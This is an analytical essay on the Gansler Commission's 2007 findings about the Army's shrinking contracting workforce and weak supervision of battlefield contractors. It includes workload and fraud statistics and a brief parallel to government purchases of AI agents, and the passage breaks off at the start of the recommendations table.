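# Government capacity to supervise battlefield contractors: the Gansler Commission and the purchase of AI agents

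## Who supervises a military contractor, and what the job requires

Supervising a contractor means checking whether a company the government pays is delivering what it promised, and acting when it is not. In Iraq and Afghanistan the United States paid companies to cook, interpret, repair equipment and build, and by 2007 their employees made up roughly half of the total force. That year a panel of retired generals and former defence officials told the Secretary of the Army that he had too few trained people to write and supervise the contracts his soldiers depended on. The panel, formally the Commission on Army Acquisition and Program Management in Expeditionary Operations, published its findings in *Urgent Reform Required* (2007). It is commonly known as the Gansler Commission, after its chairman Jacques Gansler, a former Under Secretary of Defense.

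Any buyer that hands over work, military or not, must be able to tell whether the seller did it. The buyer needs people who know the contract (what the seller promised and what the buyer may demand) and people who know the work (what a clean kitchen or safe wiring looks like). These are often different people. Government agencies have now begun to buy AI agents, software that carries out tasks over many steps, and they face the same question of whether anyone on their staff knows enough to judge the product. The military's experience is a reasonable place to look for an answer because auditors have documented it in detail.

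### The people involved

Francis (2011), testifying for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, said in *Contingency Contracting* that a good purchase needs clear and valid requirements, a sound contract, and effective management and oversight of the contractor. Management and oversight involve the most tasks. The Gansler Commission counted more than 70 functions in the phase after a contract is signed, which officials call post-award contract management. Four roles matter most in this phase.

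| Role | Who usually holds it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | A service member or Defense Department civilian with written authority | Signs, changes and ends the contract; commits government money |
| Administrative contracting officer | A contracting officer who takes over after signing, often from the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) | Leads the post-award team, deals with the contractor, watches its business and cost systems |
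| Quality assurance representative | A full-time specialist, often from DCMA | Evaluates the contractor's performance, reports deficiencies, guides the CORs |
| Contracting officer's representative (COR) | A soldier or government civilian, usually from the unit that uses the service | Watches the work on the spot and reports on it; cannot change the contract |

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) is the Pentagon agency that specialises in managing contracts after they are awarded. A contractor's employee may never serve as a contracting officer's representative (COR), so the government must fill that role with its own employees, however much other work it outsources.

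### One contract, from need to closing

Take a contract to run a dining hall at a base abroad. The case is invented, but the steps follow official doctrine and guidance.

The process begins when a commander's unit needs a service, such as meals. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operational Contract Support* (2019), the commander's staff, not the contracting office, determines what support the force needs and whether it should come from the unit's cooks, an ally, the host country or a company. If they choose a company, the unit must write a statement of work describing what it needs. For most services the preferred form is a performance work statement, which sets measurable results and leaves the method to the contractor. For meals, it would cover the number served, the serving hours and the standard of hygiene. The unit also secures the money, nominates a contracting officer's representative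 (COR) and, for larger purchases, makes its own cost estimate.

Errors at this stage are expensive because the contractor owes only what the document contains. GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2012) cites contracting staff in Afghanistan who described a dining facility built without a kitchen because the original statement of work did not include one. An inspector who checked the building against the contract might well have found nothing wrong, but officials had to prepare a separate statement of work for the kitchen.

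Next the contracting officer invites proposals, compares them and signs a contract. Officials used to specify the work in full detail and take the lowest bid. By 2007 the Pentagon was instead asking companies for their own solutions and choosing the one that seemed to offer the best value. The Gansler Commission approved of the change but pointed out that it requires more and better contracting staff. Someone has to weigh price against quality when companies propose to do different things.

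A services contract also needs a surveillance plan, which sets out how the government will check the work. The contracting officer appoints the COR by a letter that lists the COR's duties, and can either keep the post-award work or delegate it to DCMA. On LOGCAP, the Army's large logistics contract for feeding, housing and supplying deployed forces, DCMA took on much of this work. An administrative contracting officer led it, quality assurance representatives coached the CORs, and the agency had food-service experts to call on. Contracting offices seldom delegated ordinary base services, so the officer who had signed the contract usually remained responsible for supervising it and relied mainly on a COR for information. Two dining halls serving the same food could therefore get quite different supervision, depending on which contract covered them.

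The COR does most of the daily checking. The amount of checking depends on the contract's length, complexity and value and on the contractor, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracting Officer's Representatives Guidebook* (2022). An inspector can sample at random, examine everything, or run periodic tests. In the dining hall this might mean counting diners, reading the refrigerator thermometers and looking under the counters after closing. The COR keeps a file of correspondence, problems and assessments, including favourable ones, because the contracting officer may later need it as evidence.

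Next, the COR compares the work with the terms of the contract and, if the appointment letter allows it, accepts the work for the government. The COR then documents the receiving report and confirms that the invoice is in order, and the finance office pays. A COR who signs without checking the work in effect lets the contractor certify it. The guidebook's advice is never to accept anything when unsure.

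Closing the contract is tedious and easy to put off. Officials settle the final payments and any remaining claims, and account for government property. If the caterer used the Army's ovens, a property administrator has to find out where they are and who pays for any that are broken.

### Why nobody can simply give an order

Unlike a soldier, who must obey a commander's lawful orders, a contractor has to do only what the contract requires. Under the U.S. Army's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operational Contract Support* (2025), a manual that the Navy and Marine Corps also use, command authority does not include the power to make binding contracts for the government. A contractor's obligations do not include the "other duties as assigned" found in many job descriptions. If a colonel wants a midnight meal for a returning patrol and the contract covers three meals a day,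 the caterer can either decline or serve the meal and send a bill.

Officials call an agreement of that second kind an unauthorized commitment, which does not bind the government because the person who made it lacked the authority. In one of the manual's examples, a commander learns that an essential service contract is about to expire and tells the local manager to carry on while the staff arranges an extension. This is improper, though any sensible person might do the same. The contractor will probably bill for the extra days, and the commander may be personally liable unless an official with the right authority approves the deal afterwards.

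The contracting officer has even less control over subcontractors, because the government has a legal relationship only with the prime contractor. If the caterer hires a local firm to clean, the officer cannot direct the cleaners and has to go through the caterer.

The COR works under the same restriction and may not promise extra work, alter the contract or waive one of its terms, even by accident. The U.S. Army tells units to take performance problems to the contracting officer and not to the contractor's managers, because an instruction that goes beyond the contract can add costs, which the contractor may charge to the government. Even a friendly "that will do for today" may amount to a waiver. The contracting officer holds the remedies, and can reject the work or have the contractor redo it, withhold fees, stop the work, formally demand that the contractor fix the problem, decline to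 renew the contract, or terminate it. He can also record the failure in the government's database of past performance.

The contracting officer, who has the power to act, is often somewhere else and depends on the contracting officer's representative (COR), who lacks that power, to report what is happening. The COR has to recognise the fault, know that it breaches the contract, and report it to an officer with time to respond. Poor training is one reason this fails. GAO auditors met a COR in Afghanistan who was directing a contractor's construction work and ordering corrections without any word from the contracting officer. He did not know that this might exceed his authority. He had never received the contract-specific training that the contracting officer was supposed to give him, and contracting staff said officers were frequently too busy awarding contracts to provide it.

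Many CORs also do this work alongside another job. The Gansler Commission called their use in the war zone a "pick-up game" at best. The U.S. Army still permits part-time CORs, but it now wants them to be trained and qualified in the subject. If they lack expertise, it holds the commander responsible as well as the contracting office.

### What the buyer cannot see

Economists call this situation the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, who has interests of its own and usually knows more about the task than the principal does. Part of the problem is hidden action, in which the principal sees some of the results but not what the agent did to produce them. The Gansler Commission heard of cases in which officials had difficulty knowing whether a contractor had performed at all. If a power station urgently needs repairs and nobody is there to monitor them, only the contractor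 knows whether they are taking place.

Monitoring reduces the problem, at a price. A little arithmetic shows what the buyer gets for that price. Suppose the caterer saves an amount *s* each time it skips the nightly deep clean, and loses an amount *F* if the COR reports it and the contracting officer cuts the payment. The COR visits on a fraction *q* of nights and, when the kitchen is dirty, recognises the fact with probability *r*. Looking only at the money, the caterer does better to clean when

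*q* × *r* × *F* > *s*.

If the saving is $1,000 and the penalty is $5,000, *q* × *r* must be greater than one fifth to deter the caterer. A COR who always recognises a badly cleaned kitchen needs to visit more than one night in five, and a COR who recognises it half the time needs to visit more than two nights in five. A COR who misses the problem four times out of five cannot deter the caterer even by visiting every night. More visits make up for weak expertise only to a point, after which the buyer needs a different inspector or a much larger penalty.

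Real contractors are less calculating than this. Many do careful work out of pride or because they want the next contract, and these need less checking. But a penalty does nothing about a fault that the contractor has not noticed either, so somebody competent has to find it.

The same problem exists inside the government. A contracting officer in another city cannot see whether the COR walked through the kitchen. The U.S. Army therefore expects units to track the quality and timeliness of their CORs' reports, which requires someone with the time to do it.

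### Tanks and meals

The Gansler Commission compared buying a tank with providing meals to soldiers to explain why a dining hall is hard to supervise. Before a factory builds a tank, armour officers, engineers and logisticians spend years writing detailed design and performance specifications, consulting tank builders and outside experts. The tank is then built in the United States, in a plant with resident staff from the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), and officials amend the contract as problems emerge. A soldier who needs a meal cannot wait years. He needs it wherever he is, in the right quantity, perhaps in a dangerous place. He takes his request to a contracting office, where neither he nor the contracting officer has anyone to help define what is needed.

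The comparison is somewhat unfair. A tank is far more complicated than a dinner, and it is manageable largely because the government assigns so many experts to it. If a dining hall got the same attention, much of the difference would disappear.

Services are harder to inspect than goods. An official can inspect a delivery of air conditioners, reject the faulty ones, and test another from the storeroom a month later. But if nobody checked on Tuesday whether the cook kept the chicken at a safe temperature, it is hard to find out on Friday, because the meal has been eaten. A service also goes on for months with changing staff, so a good inspection in March is weak evidence about April. Diners help a little because they notice cold food, but they don't see how many meals the contractor billed for.

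Under performance-based contracts, the Department of Defense directs surveillance at the contractor's performance rather than its methods. This is sensible because a caterer should know more about running a kitchen than an infantry unit does, but it depends on the buyer being able to observe the results in time. The first visible sign of poor food hygiene may be a battalion falling ill, so a prudent COR will want to know how the cooks handle the meat.

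### The same question for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and making choices along the way. For example, an agent might receive a benefits claim, search several databases, request a missing document, compare the evidence with the rules and draft a decision. A chatbot that answers a single question is not an agent. If an agency buys an agent, probably as a service that the vendor runs and updates, the official in charge sees the draft decision but may not see that the system skipped a database or misread a date. The vendor knows far more than she does about how often this happens. The system can log its steps, but the log is useful only to someone who can recognise a wrong step. The agency therefore needs someone who knows what the vendor promised and someone who knows benefits claims, as it would with a human contractor. It also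 needs an expert, such as a data scientist, who knows how these systems fail.

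## Fewer contract staff and more contracts, 1990 to 2006

In 1990 the Army had about 10,000 people in contracting. By 1996 it had about 5,500, and the number stayed near that level through the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) shrank from 23,960 civilian staff in 1990 to 9,899 by the time the Gansler Commission reported in 2007. Meanwhile the Army's contract spending more than quadrupled. Officials caused the shortage by cutting staff and outsourcing work at the same time.

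### The case for cutting

When the Cold War ended, officials generally assumed that defence budgets would fall and that the Pentagon could buy new weapons more slowly. They also expected better management, training and technology to let fewer people handle the remaining purchases. Some of this happened. In the second half of the 1990s the Pentagon introduced more than 40 reforms. Among other things, these let staff use a credit card for purchases of up to $2,500, which rarely need a trained negotiator, and a simplified procedure for those of up to $100,000.

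According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Workforce*, Congress believed that staff numbers had fallen more slowly than the defence budget and that the Pentagon was spending more than it needed to on administering its purchases. Money saved on staff could go to other priorities, including new weapons. An outside commission had observed in 1995 that defence companies had made large-scale changes to cope with lower spending, while the Pentagon's buying organisations had hardly changed.

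The cuts to contract staff came with some condescension toward them. At a Senate hearing on the Gansler Commission's findings in December 2007, Senator John Thune recalled Congress's "incessant reference to a 'shopper corps'" in the mid to late 1990s. He said there was now broad agreement that the cuts "probably went too far".

The best-known measure is the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1996, which Gansler described to the senators as requiring a cut of 25 percent. GAO's *Defense Acquisition Organizations* (1998) reports that the act required the Pentagon to prepare a plan to cut its acquisition workforce by 25 percent over five years, beginning in October 1995, and to actually cut 15,000 people in the first year. Congress then raised the required cut to 30,000 over two years, and later acts required 25,000 more in 1998 and again in 1999. The Secretary of Defense could reduce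 those last two figures if he certified that the full cut would harm readiness and the management of purchases. By then the Pentagon was arguing that it had already cut more than Congress required, and it opposed a House proposal to cut another 70,000 people.

GAO put the potential saving from the 1996 and 1997 staff cuts at about $3.2 billion, multiplying the 59,974 people who left the rolls by an average salary and benefits of $53,000. The auditors could not trace that money in the Pentagon's accounts, and warned that early-retirement payments, overtime and the hiring of companies to do the same work might reduce the saving. Some of the reduction in staff was only a reclassification. The Army abolished its Information Systems Command, which accounted for 16,607 of the 24,092 positions that the Army's acquisition organisations lost in those two years, but moved most of the staff to an organisation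 outside the official count.

The separate argument for outsourcing was that if companies cook and repair trucks, the Army can use more of its soldiers for fighting. The Gansler Commission supported this policy and wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that contractors could do many tasks better and more cheaply, though it gave no figure for the savings. The evidence is less encouraging for expert work. In the Department of Defense Inspector General's *DOD Acquisition Workforce Reduction Trends and Impacts* (2000), seven of 14 acquisition organisations reported that hired technical support cost more than their own staff had. One put the difference for engineering support at between $20,000 and $180,000 per person per year. The auditors did not verify these claims, and the managers who made them had an interest in keeping their staff. Still, outsourcing may save money on catering but not on engineering.

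Each policy was defensible alone, but outsourcing increased the need for the contracting professionals whose numbers the Pentagon was reducing. When a company replaces an Army cook, somebody has to write and supervise the contract. The commission remarked that a commander who gains riflemen but no contracting professionals to buy his support services has lost capability. Any honest estimate of the savings from outsourcing would have included the cost of those professionals.

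### Who left

Keith Charles, the Pentagon official in charge of the civilian acquisition workforce, told Government Executive (2001) that the department had planned the cuts to its uniformed forces in great detail. With civilians, he said, "we did not pay any attention. We just cut." A year earlier, the Department of Defense Inspector General had similarly found that the department had planned how to reach the required numbers but had not matched the reductions to the skills it needed. It relied heavily on normal attrition and early buyouts, which leave employees much of the choice about who goes.

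It is hard to say how much the cuts reduced the capacity to supervise contractors, because nobody agreed on who belonged to the "acquisition workforce". The Congressional Research Service compiled estimates ranging from 25,000 to 582,000 people. The definition in the 1996 act covered nearly everyone employed by certain organisations, including doctors and security guards, but left out people who bought things for other parts of the Pentagon.

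On a slightly narrower definition, the workforce fell by half between 1990 and 1999, from 460,516 to 230,556. The number of staff in quality assurance, inspection and grading, who checked contractors' work, fell somewhat faster, by 57 percent, from 12,117 to 5,191. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which examines contractors' costs, lost 44 percent of its staff. The number of contracting officers fell by only 13 percent, but that figure covers a shorter period, from 1994 to 1999. One organisation told the Department of Defense Inspector General that after it stopped inspecting every product, some contractors said they had stopped doing so too.

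The 1996 act probably explains less of the Army's shortage than is commonly thought. Its first reductions applied from October 1995, and the Army's contracting staff had already fallen from 10,000 to about 5,500 by 1996, so most of that fall must have begun earlier, in the general reductions after the Cold War. The government then failed to rebuild the staff when the wars began. Francis reported that the Pentagon's acquisition workforce shrank by a further 2.6 percent between 2001 and 2008 while contract spending rose dramatically. The number of military contracting officers, whom the Army could most readily send to a war, fell from more than 500 in 2003 to about 280 in 2007.

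Gansler was the Pentagon's acquisition chief in 1998, when he issued the memorandum on how to count the workforce.

### The generals

In the early 1990s there were nine posts for generals or admirals in contracting, five in the Army and four in joint organisations such as DCMA's predecessor. All nine had disappeared by 2007, when the single joint post was the command of the Joint Contracting Command-Iraq/Afghanistan (JCC-I/A). The Pentagon had created it as a temporary position after 2001, and an Air Force general held it.

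Most of these posts were also lost before Congress passed its 1996 act, so the act cannot have caused those losses. The Gansler Commission's list dates the loss of the four joint posts to May 1992 and of most of the Army posts to between 1991 and 1993. The last was lost in December 1998.

The commission thought the Army's loss of generals in contracting mattered for two reasons. Such a general would have taken part in planning operations and could have pointed out that a force with so many contractors needed people to supervise them. Ambitious young officers would also avoid a career that could not lead to the top. Both points are plausible, though the panel included two retired Army generals and an admiral, who might be expected to value such posts. The Air Force, which the commission held up as the better model, had only two of its own, plus the joint one. Other differences between the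 services may have mattered more than the number of generals. The Air Force trained officers in contracting from the start of their careers, and uniformed staff made up 37 percent of its contracting workforce, against 3 percent in the Army.

### How much work for each person

The commission claimed that the Army's contracting workload had grown sevenfold with no increase in staff. The Army recorded about 52,900 contract actions in 1992 and 398,700 in 2006, counting only those worth more than $25,000. An action is any recorded step that commits or changes government money under a contract, such as awarding the contract or later amending it. Over the same period, the value of the Army's contracts rose from $23.3 billion to $100.6 billion.

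Dividing the 2006 actions by 5,500 staff gives about 72 per person, or one every three to four working days. The number of staff in 1992 was somewhere between the 10,000 of 1990 and the 5,500 of 1996, so each person handled about 5 to 10 actions that year. The load per person therefore rose by a factor of between 7 and 14, if every action takes the same amount of work.

Contract actions differ in how much work they take. At JCC-I/A, 86 percent of actions were simple purchases, which made up 30 percent of spending. The other 14 percent were complex and made up 70 percent of spending. An office in the war zone took about six weeks to choose a contractor for a $50 million project, and hundreds of small purchases could go through in that time.

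The way the Army released its money also inflated the count. It often funded contracts in monthly or even shorter instalments rather than for the full year, and each instalment required an amendment. LOGCAP alone had 141 such amendments in fiscal year 2006. The contracting office in Kuwait handled $1.6 billion in 2007 in instalments averaging $8 million, or about 200 transactions. The amendments took time, and the contracting staff complained bitterly about them, but a rise in their number does not show that the Army was buying more or that its contracts had become harder to supervise.

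Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because an $8 million instalment would exceed any sensible threshold. The Army Materiel Command, which buys the Army's major systems, counted only actions above $100,000 and still found an increase of 359 percent between 1995 and 2006. By the commission's own figures, the command's contracting staff fell by 47 percent, from 3,905 people in 1995 to 2,070 in 2006. The commission reported a fall of 53 percent, which is the share of staff that remained.

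Spending can be used to check the count of contract actions, but it is also an imperfect measure because the commission did not adjust its figures for inflation. If prices rose by 2.5 percent a year, Army contract spending grew by a factor of about 3 from 1992 to 2006, rather than 4.3. Spending per person would then have risen by a factor of between 3 and 5.5, again depending on the staff figure for 1992. This is a large increase, but well below the one implied by the number of contract actions.

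The comparison with the other services is odder. The per-person figures below are simple divisions of the totals that the Gansler Commission published.

| Service | Contract spending | Actions | Contracting staff | Actions per person | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | $100.6 billion | 398,748 | 5,821 | 69 | $17 million |
| Navy | $73.7 billion | 282,910 | 5,017 | 56 | $15 million |
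| Air Force | $180 billion | 61,000 | 6,878 | 9 | $26 million |

The Army had nearly eight times as many actions per contracting employee as the Air Force, but the Air Force had about 50 percent more dollars per employee. The Air Force may have bought in much larger lots, or it may have counted differently, since the commission took that service's figures from an Air Force briefing. Either way, the number of actions is a poor guide to which service was short of people. The commission complained that it could not get consistent data on the Army's contracting staff, which is why the table lists 5,821 people and the commission's text gives about 5,500.

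The Pentagon-wide figures for the 1990s are milder. The number of contract actions above $100,000, which the Department of Defense Inspector General considered the most work, rose by 28 percent between 1990 and 1999, and total spending fell slightly. But spending on services and construction rose by 43 percent while spending on supplies and equipment fell by 26 percent, so a smaller staff had more of the contracts hardest to inspect.

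The sevenfold figure is therefore best treated as a sign of a problem, not a measure of its size. Most of the evidence is consistent with the workload per person having risen several times over. None of these figures includes the number of inspections or the hours spent watching contractors work.

### Warnings before the invasion of Iraq

GAO put the Pentagon's contract management on its list of high-risk government activities in 1992, when the cuts had barely started. Francis later recalled that GAO also raised concerns in 1997 about how the department managed and used contractors supporting its forces in Bosnia. The 1997 warning was closer to what followed, because Bosnia was also a deployment that relied on companies for support.

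The Department of Defense Inspector General issued the most detailed warning in February 2000. Nine of the 14 organisations its auditors visited said they had too few staff to manage requirements, and four said they were reviewing purchases less carefully or more slowly. Only one said it could not cover for reservists sent on operations, a problem that would become widespread in a large war. The Pentagon had not closed 116,954 contracts on which work was complete. The auditors credited the reforms with offsetting part of the loss, but concluded that staff cuts had clearly outpaced productivity gains. They expected another 55,000 or so experienced people to leave by 2005.

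The Gansler Commission cited another warning, a May 2001 study of Army acquisition management by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation. The study graded the services red, yellow or green. The Army got red for how it defined its requirements, a task spread across 16 offices with little coordination, while the Navy and the Air Force got green. The Army also got red for the promotion rates of its acquisition officers. These are recognisably the weaknesses that later caused trouble in Iraq.

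But the same study rated the Army red for the efficiency of its acquisition workforce, because it had more acquisition staff than the other services per dollar spent on research and procurement. A reader in 2001 could have taken that as a reason to cut further. Most of the acquisition workforce dealt with weapons. The Army may well have had too many people in its weapons offices and too few to buy and supervise meals and repairs, but the measure could not show this because it counted them all together.

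The Army had deployed to Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo in the decade before the invasion of Iraq. People who were in Iraq at the start told the commission they had found no operational plan for contracting support.

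## What the Gansler Commission found and recommended in 2007

Pete Geren, the Secretary of the Army, set up the Gansler Commission in 2007 to learn from the Army's buying in Iraq, Kuwait and Afghanistan before the next deployment. On 31 October the commission told him that many of the contracting staff the Army had sent were unqualified for their posts, and that they spent most of their time awarding contracts and very little supervising them. It asked for about 2,000 more people, ten more generals or admirals, and a single Army command for contracting.

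### Six members and 122 interviews

Geren chose people who knew the Pentagon from the inside, but nobody from an audit agency. Two were retired Army generals: David Maddox, who had commanded the Army in Europe, and Leon Salomon, who had run the Army Materiel Command. David Oliver, a retired rear admiral, had headed the budget office of the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led administration that governed Iraq after the invasion. David Berteau and George Singley had been senior civilians in the Pentagon. Some members also knew the contractors' side. Oliver was running the American defence business of EADS, a European aerospace group, and Berteau and Singley had been executives at SAIC, a large contractor.

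The commission had about eight weeks. McMahon and Sheftick (2007), in *Gansler Commission Cites Systemic Problems in Army Contracting*, date its appointment to mid-September, but it was already hearing testimony on 6 September. At the Senate hearing that December, Gansler spoke of a 45-day timetable and 122 interviews. The commissioners interviewed staff in the war zone by video link. They began with the commander of the Joint Contracting Command-Iraq/Afghanistan (JCC-I/A), then heard the next level of leaders and then the working-level staff, each without their superiors present. Gansler (2008) made the same point to the House the following April. Separating the ranks was a sensible precaution, since a captain may hesitate to admit in front of a colonel that contracts were going unchecked.

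The Gansler Commission's witnesses agreed almost completely about what was wrong, and the commissioners found this compelling. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it may seem, because 39 of the roughly 120 people the commission thanked for taking part came from one Army contracting brigade in Kuwait, and overworked staff are likely to say they need more colleagues. The commission listed none of the 120 as a contracting officer's representative (COR), so it probably learned about CORs mainly from other people. Still, some contractors described similar problems. Their trade association had complained in 2004 that too few contracting officers were on the scene to make timely decisions, and companies told the commission that many of the problems from that time remained.

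The commission left three subjects to inquiries already under way. Lieutenant General Ross Thompson was leading an Army task force on fraud, waste and abuse in current contracts. Claude Kicklighter, the Pentagon's inspector general, was examining whether the military could account for its equipment, and Ambassador Patrick Kennedy of the State Department was reviewing private security contracts. This was a reasonable division of labour, but it meant the commission did not measure how much money weak supervision had cost. The commission took the inconsistent figures on the Army's contracting staff as a sign that nobody was in charge of them.

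### Who did the buying

The commission held that expeditionary contracting, which means buying for forces deployed abroad or in an emergency, needs military staff. The Army can train a soldier alongside the unit he will support and then send both to war. The commission reported that 3 percent of the Army's contracting staff were military, compared with 37 percent of the Air Force's, but the staff totals it published give a smaller gap. They show 279 military staff out of 5,821 in the Army, or about 5 percent, and 2,136 out of 6,878 in the Air Force, or 31 percent. The Air Force's share was thus about six times the Army's, rather than twelve.

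In the autumn of 2007 the Army had 58 military and 20 civilian contracting officers in Kuwait, Iraq and Afghanistan, excluding the Army Corps of Engineers, which handles construction. JCC-I/A needed 171 military contracting officers, and more than 100 of them came from the Air Force. The Pentagon had made the Army responsible for contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the Army filled only 80 percent of its posts at JCC-I/A, even after that number was reduced. The Air Force was about to take over 12 of the vacancies. Air Force Major General Darryl Scott, who led the command, had given up asking for more people. His office processed about 38,000 contract actions a year, about 220 per contracting officer, though most were small purchases and about 30 hired buyers helped with those.

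The Army had thousands of civilian contracting specialists at home and might have sent more of them to war zones. It could legally order them to go, though they could resign rather than obey. But every witness in the first two weeks of the commission's hearings said such an order was illegal. Because almost everyone believed this, the Army relied on volunteers, and it took those who offered rather than those with the right skills.

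Civil servants had little reason to volunteer to deploy. Deployed soldiers and many contractor employees received tax advantages that civil servants did not. Injured civil servants got immediate treatment but no long-term medical cover, and their life insurance excluded acts of war. A volunteer's home office paid the travel costs and could not hire a replacement, so managers discouraged people from going. More money for contracting staff would not have solved this without changes to the personnel rules.

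The Gansler Commission also looked at formal qualifications. Under a 1990 law, the Pentagon certifies contracting staff at three levels according to their education, training and experience. In the Army, 56 percent of military officers in contracting and 53 percent of civilians held the certificate their post required. Scott put the share in the war zone at 38 percent. That figure comes from one commander and covers a small group, but if it is right, the Army was sending its less qualified staff to the harder job. A certificate is only a rough guide to competence. Senior Army contracting officials thought the Defense Acquisition University's online courses were inadequate for wartime buying, and many had set up their own.

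JCC-I/A ran 16 regional contracting centres, nine under Army officers and seven under Air Force officers. The difference in experience between the Army and Air Force officers was the commission's clearest evidence of what the Army's career system produced.

| | Army | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| When officers enter contracting | After about seven or eight years' service | At the start, as second lieutenants |
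| Heads of regional contracting centres | 9 | 7 |
| Their average contracting experience | 3.5 years | 13.5 years |
| Heads with the highest certification | 3 of 9 | 7 of 7 |
| Share of assigned JCC-I/A posts filled | 80 percent | 100 percent |

An Army officer who moved into contracting at mid-career had the rank to command an office but had never learned the work. One told the commission, "I am assigned to a field grade command with lieutenant qualifications." Scott gave the complex contracts to Air Force officers and gave Army officers small purchases, simple services and minor construction. This was prudent, but it also kept the Army officers from learning to handle large contracts. The late start did have one advantage, since officers who had led soldiers understood what a unit needed. Their Air Force colleagues valued this, and the commission wanted future contracting officers to keep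 spending at least two years in a combat branch.

The Air Force attached its contracting squadrons to the wings they would support, so the two trained and deployed together. The squadrons bought for their wings at home and did the same work abroad. Still, Air Force contracting officers needed about six weeks to adjust to the war zone's pace, and some testimony suggested that their service, too, had begun to value them less.

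The commission's other model was the US Special Operations Command, which controls the military's elite units. It kept a small contracting cell that trained its people before deployment and reviewed their large purchases quickly. Members of the cell visited units for informal audits, and deployed staff could use a collection of sample statements of work. Army contracting officers had nothing comparable and often wrote a new statement for a service that another office had already bought. Sharing samples would cost little. But the cell bought things like cold-weather clothing, vehicle repairs and small construction projects, and the arrangement might not work for feeding an army.

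Both comparisons concern how the organisations trained and deployed people. The commission did not compare contract results, such as how often work was late, faulty or overpriced. A head with 13 years' experience plausibly buys better than one with three, but the commission left that to be inferred.

### After the contract was signed

The commission found contract supervision alarming. Officials were formally closing only about 5 percent of completed contracts in Iraq. While a contract stays open, nobody can be sure what the government still owes or whether it has got its equipment back. The low figure is weak evidence of bad work, since a contractor may build a good road and leave the paperwork open for years. The Pentagon also had a large backlog in peacetime.

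JCC-I/A had too few people to monitor every contract, so it monitored the ones that seemed riskiest. It paid close attention to contracts for concrete barriers, which troops urgently needed, and none to contracts that seemed low-risk until somebody complained. These were sensible priorities for a short-staffed buyer, but people complain only about problems they can see.

The Gansler Commission described an unwatched power station twice, in different ways. In one passage, only the contractor knows whether somebody is sabotaging the completed work every night, and in the other, only the contractor knows whether the work is being done at all. The commission named no station, and the example is probably an illustration rather than a documented case. The two versions describe different failures. A contractor who is losing ground to saboteurs may be honest and need help, while one who is doing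 nothing should not be paid. An official who never visits the site cannot tell which kind of contractor he has.

The contracting officer's representatives (CORs) should have made these visits. The commission described the typical COR as a young soldier who had no experience in the role and did it as an extra duty. Most knew something about the work being done. The COR on a vehicle contract, for example, generally came from the motor pool. But they lacked knowledge of the contract, because they received little training, and the training they did receive suited a quieter, safer posting. Some commanders made unwanted soldiers CORs to move them to the other side of the base. There were too few CORs, and they moved on so often that contracts were left without one.

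JCC-I/A responded by requiring its contracting officers to speak to each COR once a month. This was better than nothing, but a monthly conversation cannot make up for a COR who does not know what to look for. The commission did not count the CORs or the contracts that lacked one, so its account describes the problem without showing how widespread it was.

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) could in principle have filled the gap, but it handled little in the war zone beyond LOGCAP. The contracting officers who had awarded the other contracts could also have supervised them, but they were too busy awarding more. That choice is predictable under pressure, because a unit without water will complain to the contracting office the same day, while poor supervision may not come to light for a year.

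The commission reported that auditors from three agencies already outnumbered the government's contracting staff in the field, and it opposed sending more. Auditors do useful work, and JCC-I/A met them every week to decide which problems needed attention first. But they mostly examine records after the event. If nobody recorded whether the contractor repaired the generator in March, an auditor who arrives in September has little to examine. The commission thought the Army needed so many auditors partly because it had neglected the staff who might have prevented the problems.

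Weak supervision was also hard on honest contractors. Firms complained that government staff rotated constantly and that contractors were left dealing with officials in the United States who knew little about conditions in the war zone. Some also objected to fixed-price construction contracts. A builder who cannot predict attacks or road closures adds a margin for them, and the government pays that margin even if neither occurs. These firms preferred contracts that reimbursed their costs. Such contracts would move the risk to the government and require officials to check whether the costs were real and reasonable, but the commission had found that the war zone lacked people who could analyse prices.

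### The fraud cases

The Gansler Commission used fraud figures to argue for better training, although it was not supposed to investigate fraud. In September 2007 the Army's Criminal Investigation Command had 78 open cases of contract fraud involving government personnel in Kuwait, Iraq and Afghanistan. Of these, 77 involved the Army and one involved the Air Force, although the Air Force supplied 70 percent of the contracting staff and the Army 28 percent. The commission called the disparity "striking" and suggested that the Air Force's thorough training helped to prevent fraud. At the December hearing, Senator John Thune cited the concentration of cases in the Army.

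The commission compared each service's share of professional buyers with its share of cases, but most of the people under investigation were not professional buyers. Of the 96 Army suspects, 18 were contracting officers and 21 were CORs. The remaining 57 had other roles, such as managing funds, giving technical advice or sitting on a board that chose contractors. So although the numbers seem to imply that the Army's contracting staff were nearly 200 times as likely as the Air Force's to figure in a case, they don't measure that likelihood.

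The Army would have had more cases among CORs and advisers even if its people were no more dishonest than those in the other services, because it had most of the ground troops who used the contracts, and units generally appoint CORs from their own ranks. A fair comparison would need the number of people from each service who handled contracts in any capacity, which the commission did not have.

A rough comparison of contracting officers alone is possible. Seven of the 103 people involved in the cases were not from the Army. Even if all seven were Air Force contracting officers, the assumption least favourable to the commission's argument, the Army's rate would be about six times the Air Force's, based on the staff shares the commission used. Those shares appear to leave out the Army's contracting office in Kuwait. Adding its 30 contracting officers to the Army's 51 at JCC-I/A, and comparing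 them with at least 100 from the Air Force, lowers the ratio to about three. A gap therefore probably remains, but it is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

Even this smaller gap is uncertain. The staff figures describe a single moment in 2007, while the cases may go back to years when the Army did more of the buying. Open investigations may not end in convictions. All the data came from the Army's investigators, and the Air Force's own investigators may have been pursuing cases that the commission never saw.

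It is also unclear whether training was the reason. Training can prevent honest mistakes, and it may teach people which gifts they have to refuse. It does less for someone who knows that a bribe is illegal and takes it. An officer who works alone around large amounts of cash, with a superior too busy to read his files, has an unusual opportunity for fraud, whatever his training. More experienced colleagues might reduce fraud by noticing it. The figures fit weak supervision at least as well, and that explanation would lead to closer supervision of the buyers rather than more training.

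The breakdown of suspects supports one of the commission's concerns. Four out of five Army suspects were not contracting officers, so a reform limited to the contracting profession would have missed most of them.

### What the commission asked for

The commission grouped its proposals under four recommendations.

| Recommendation | Main measures |
|---|---|
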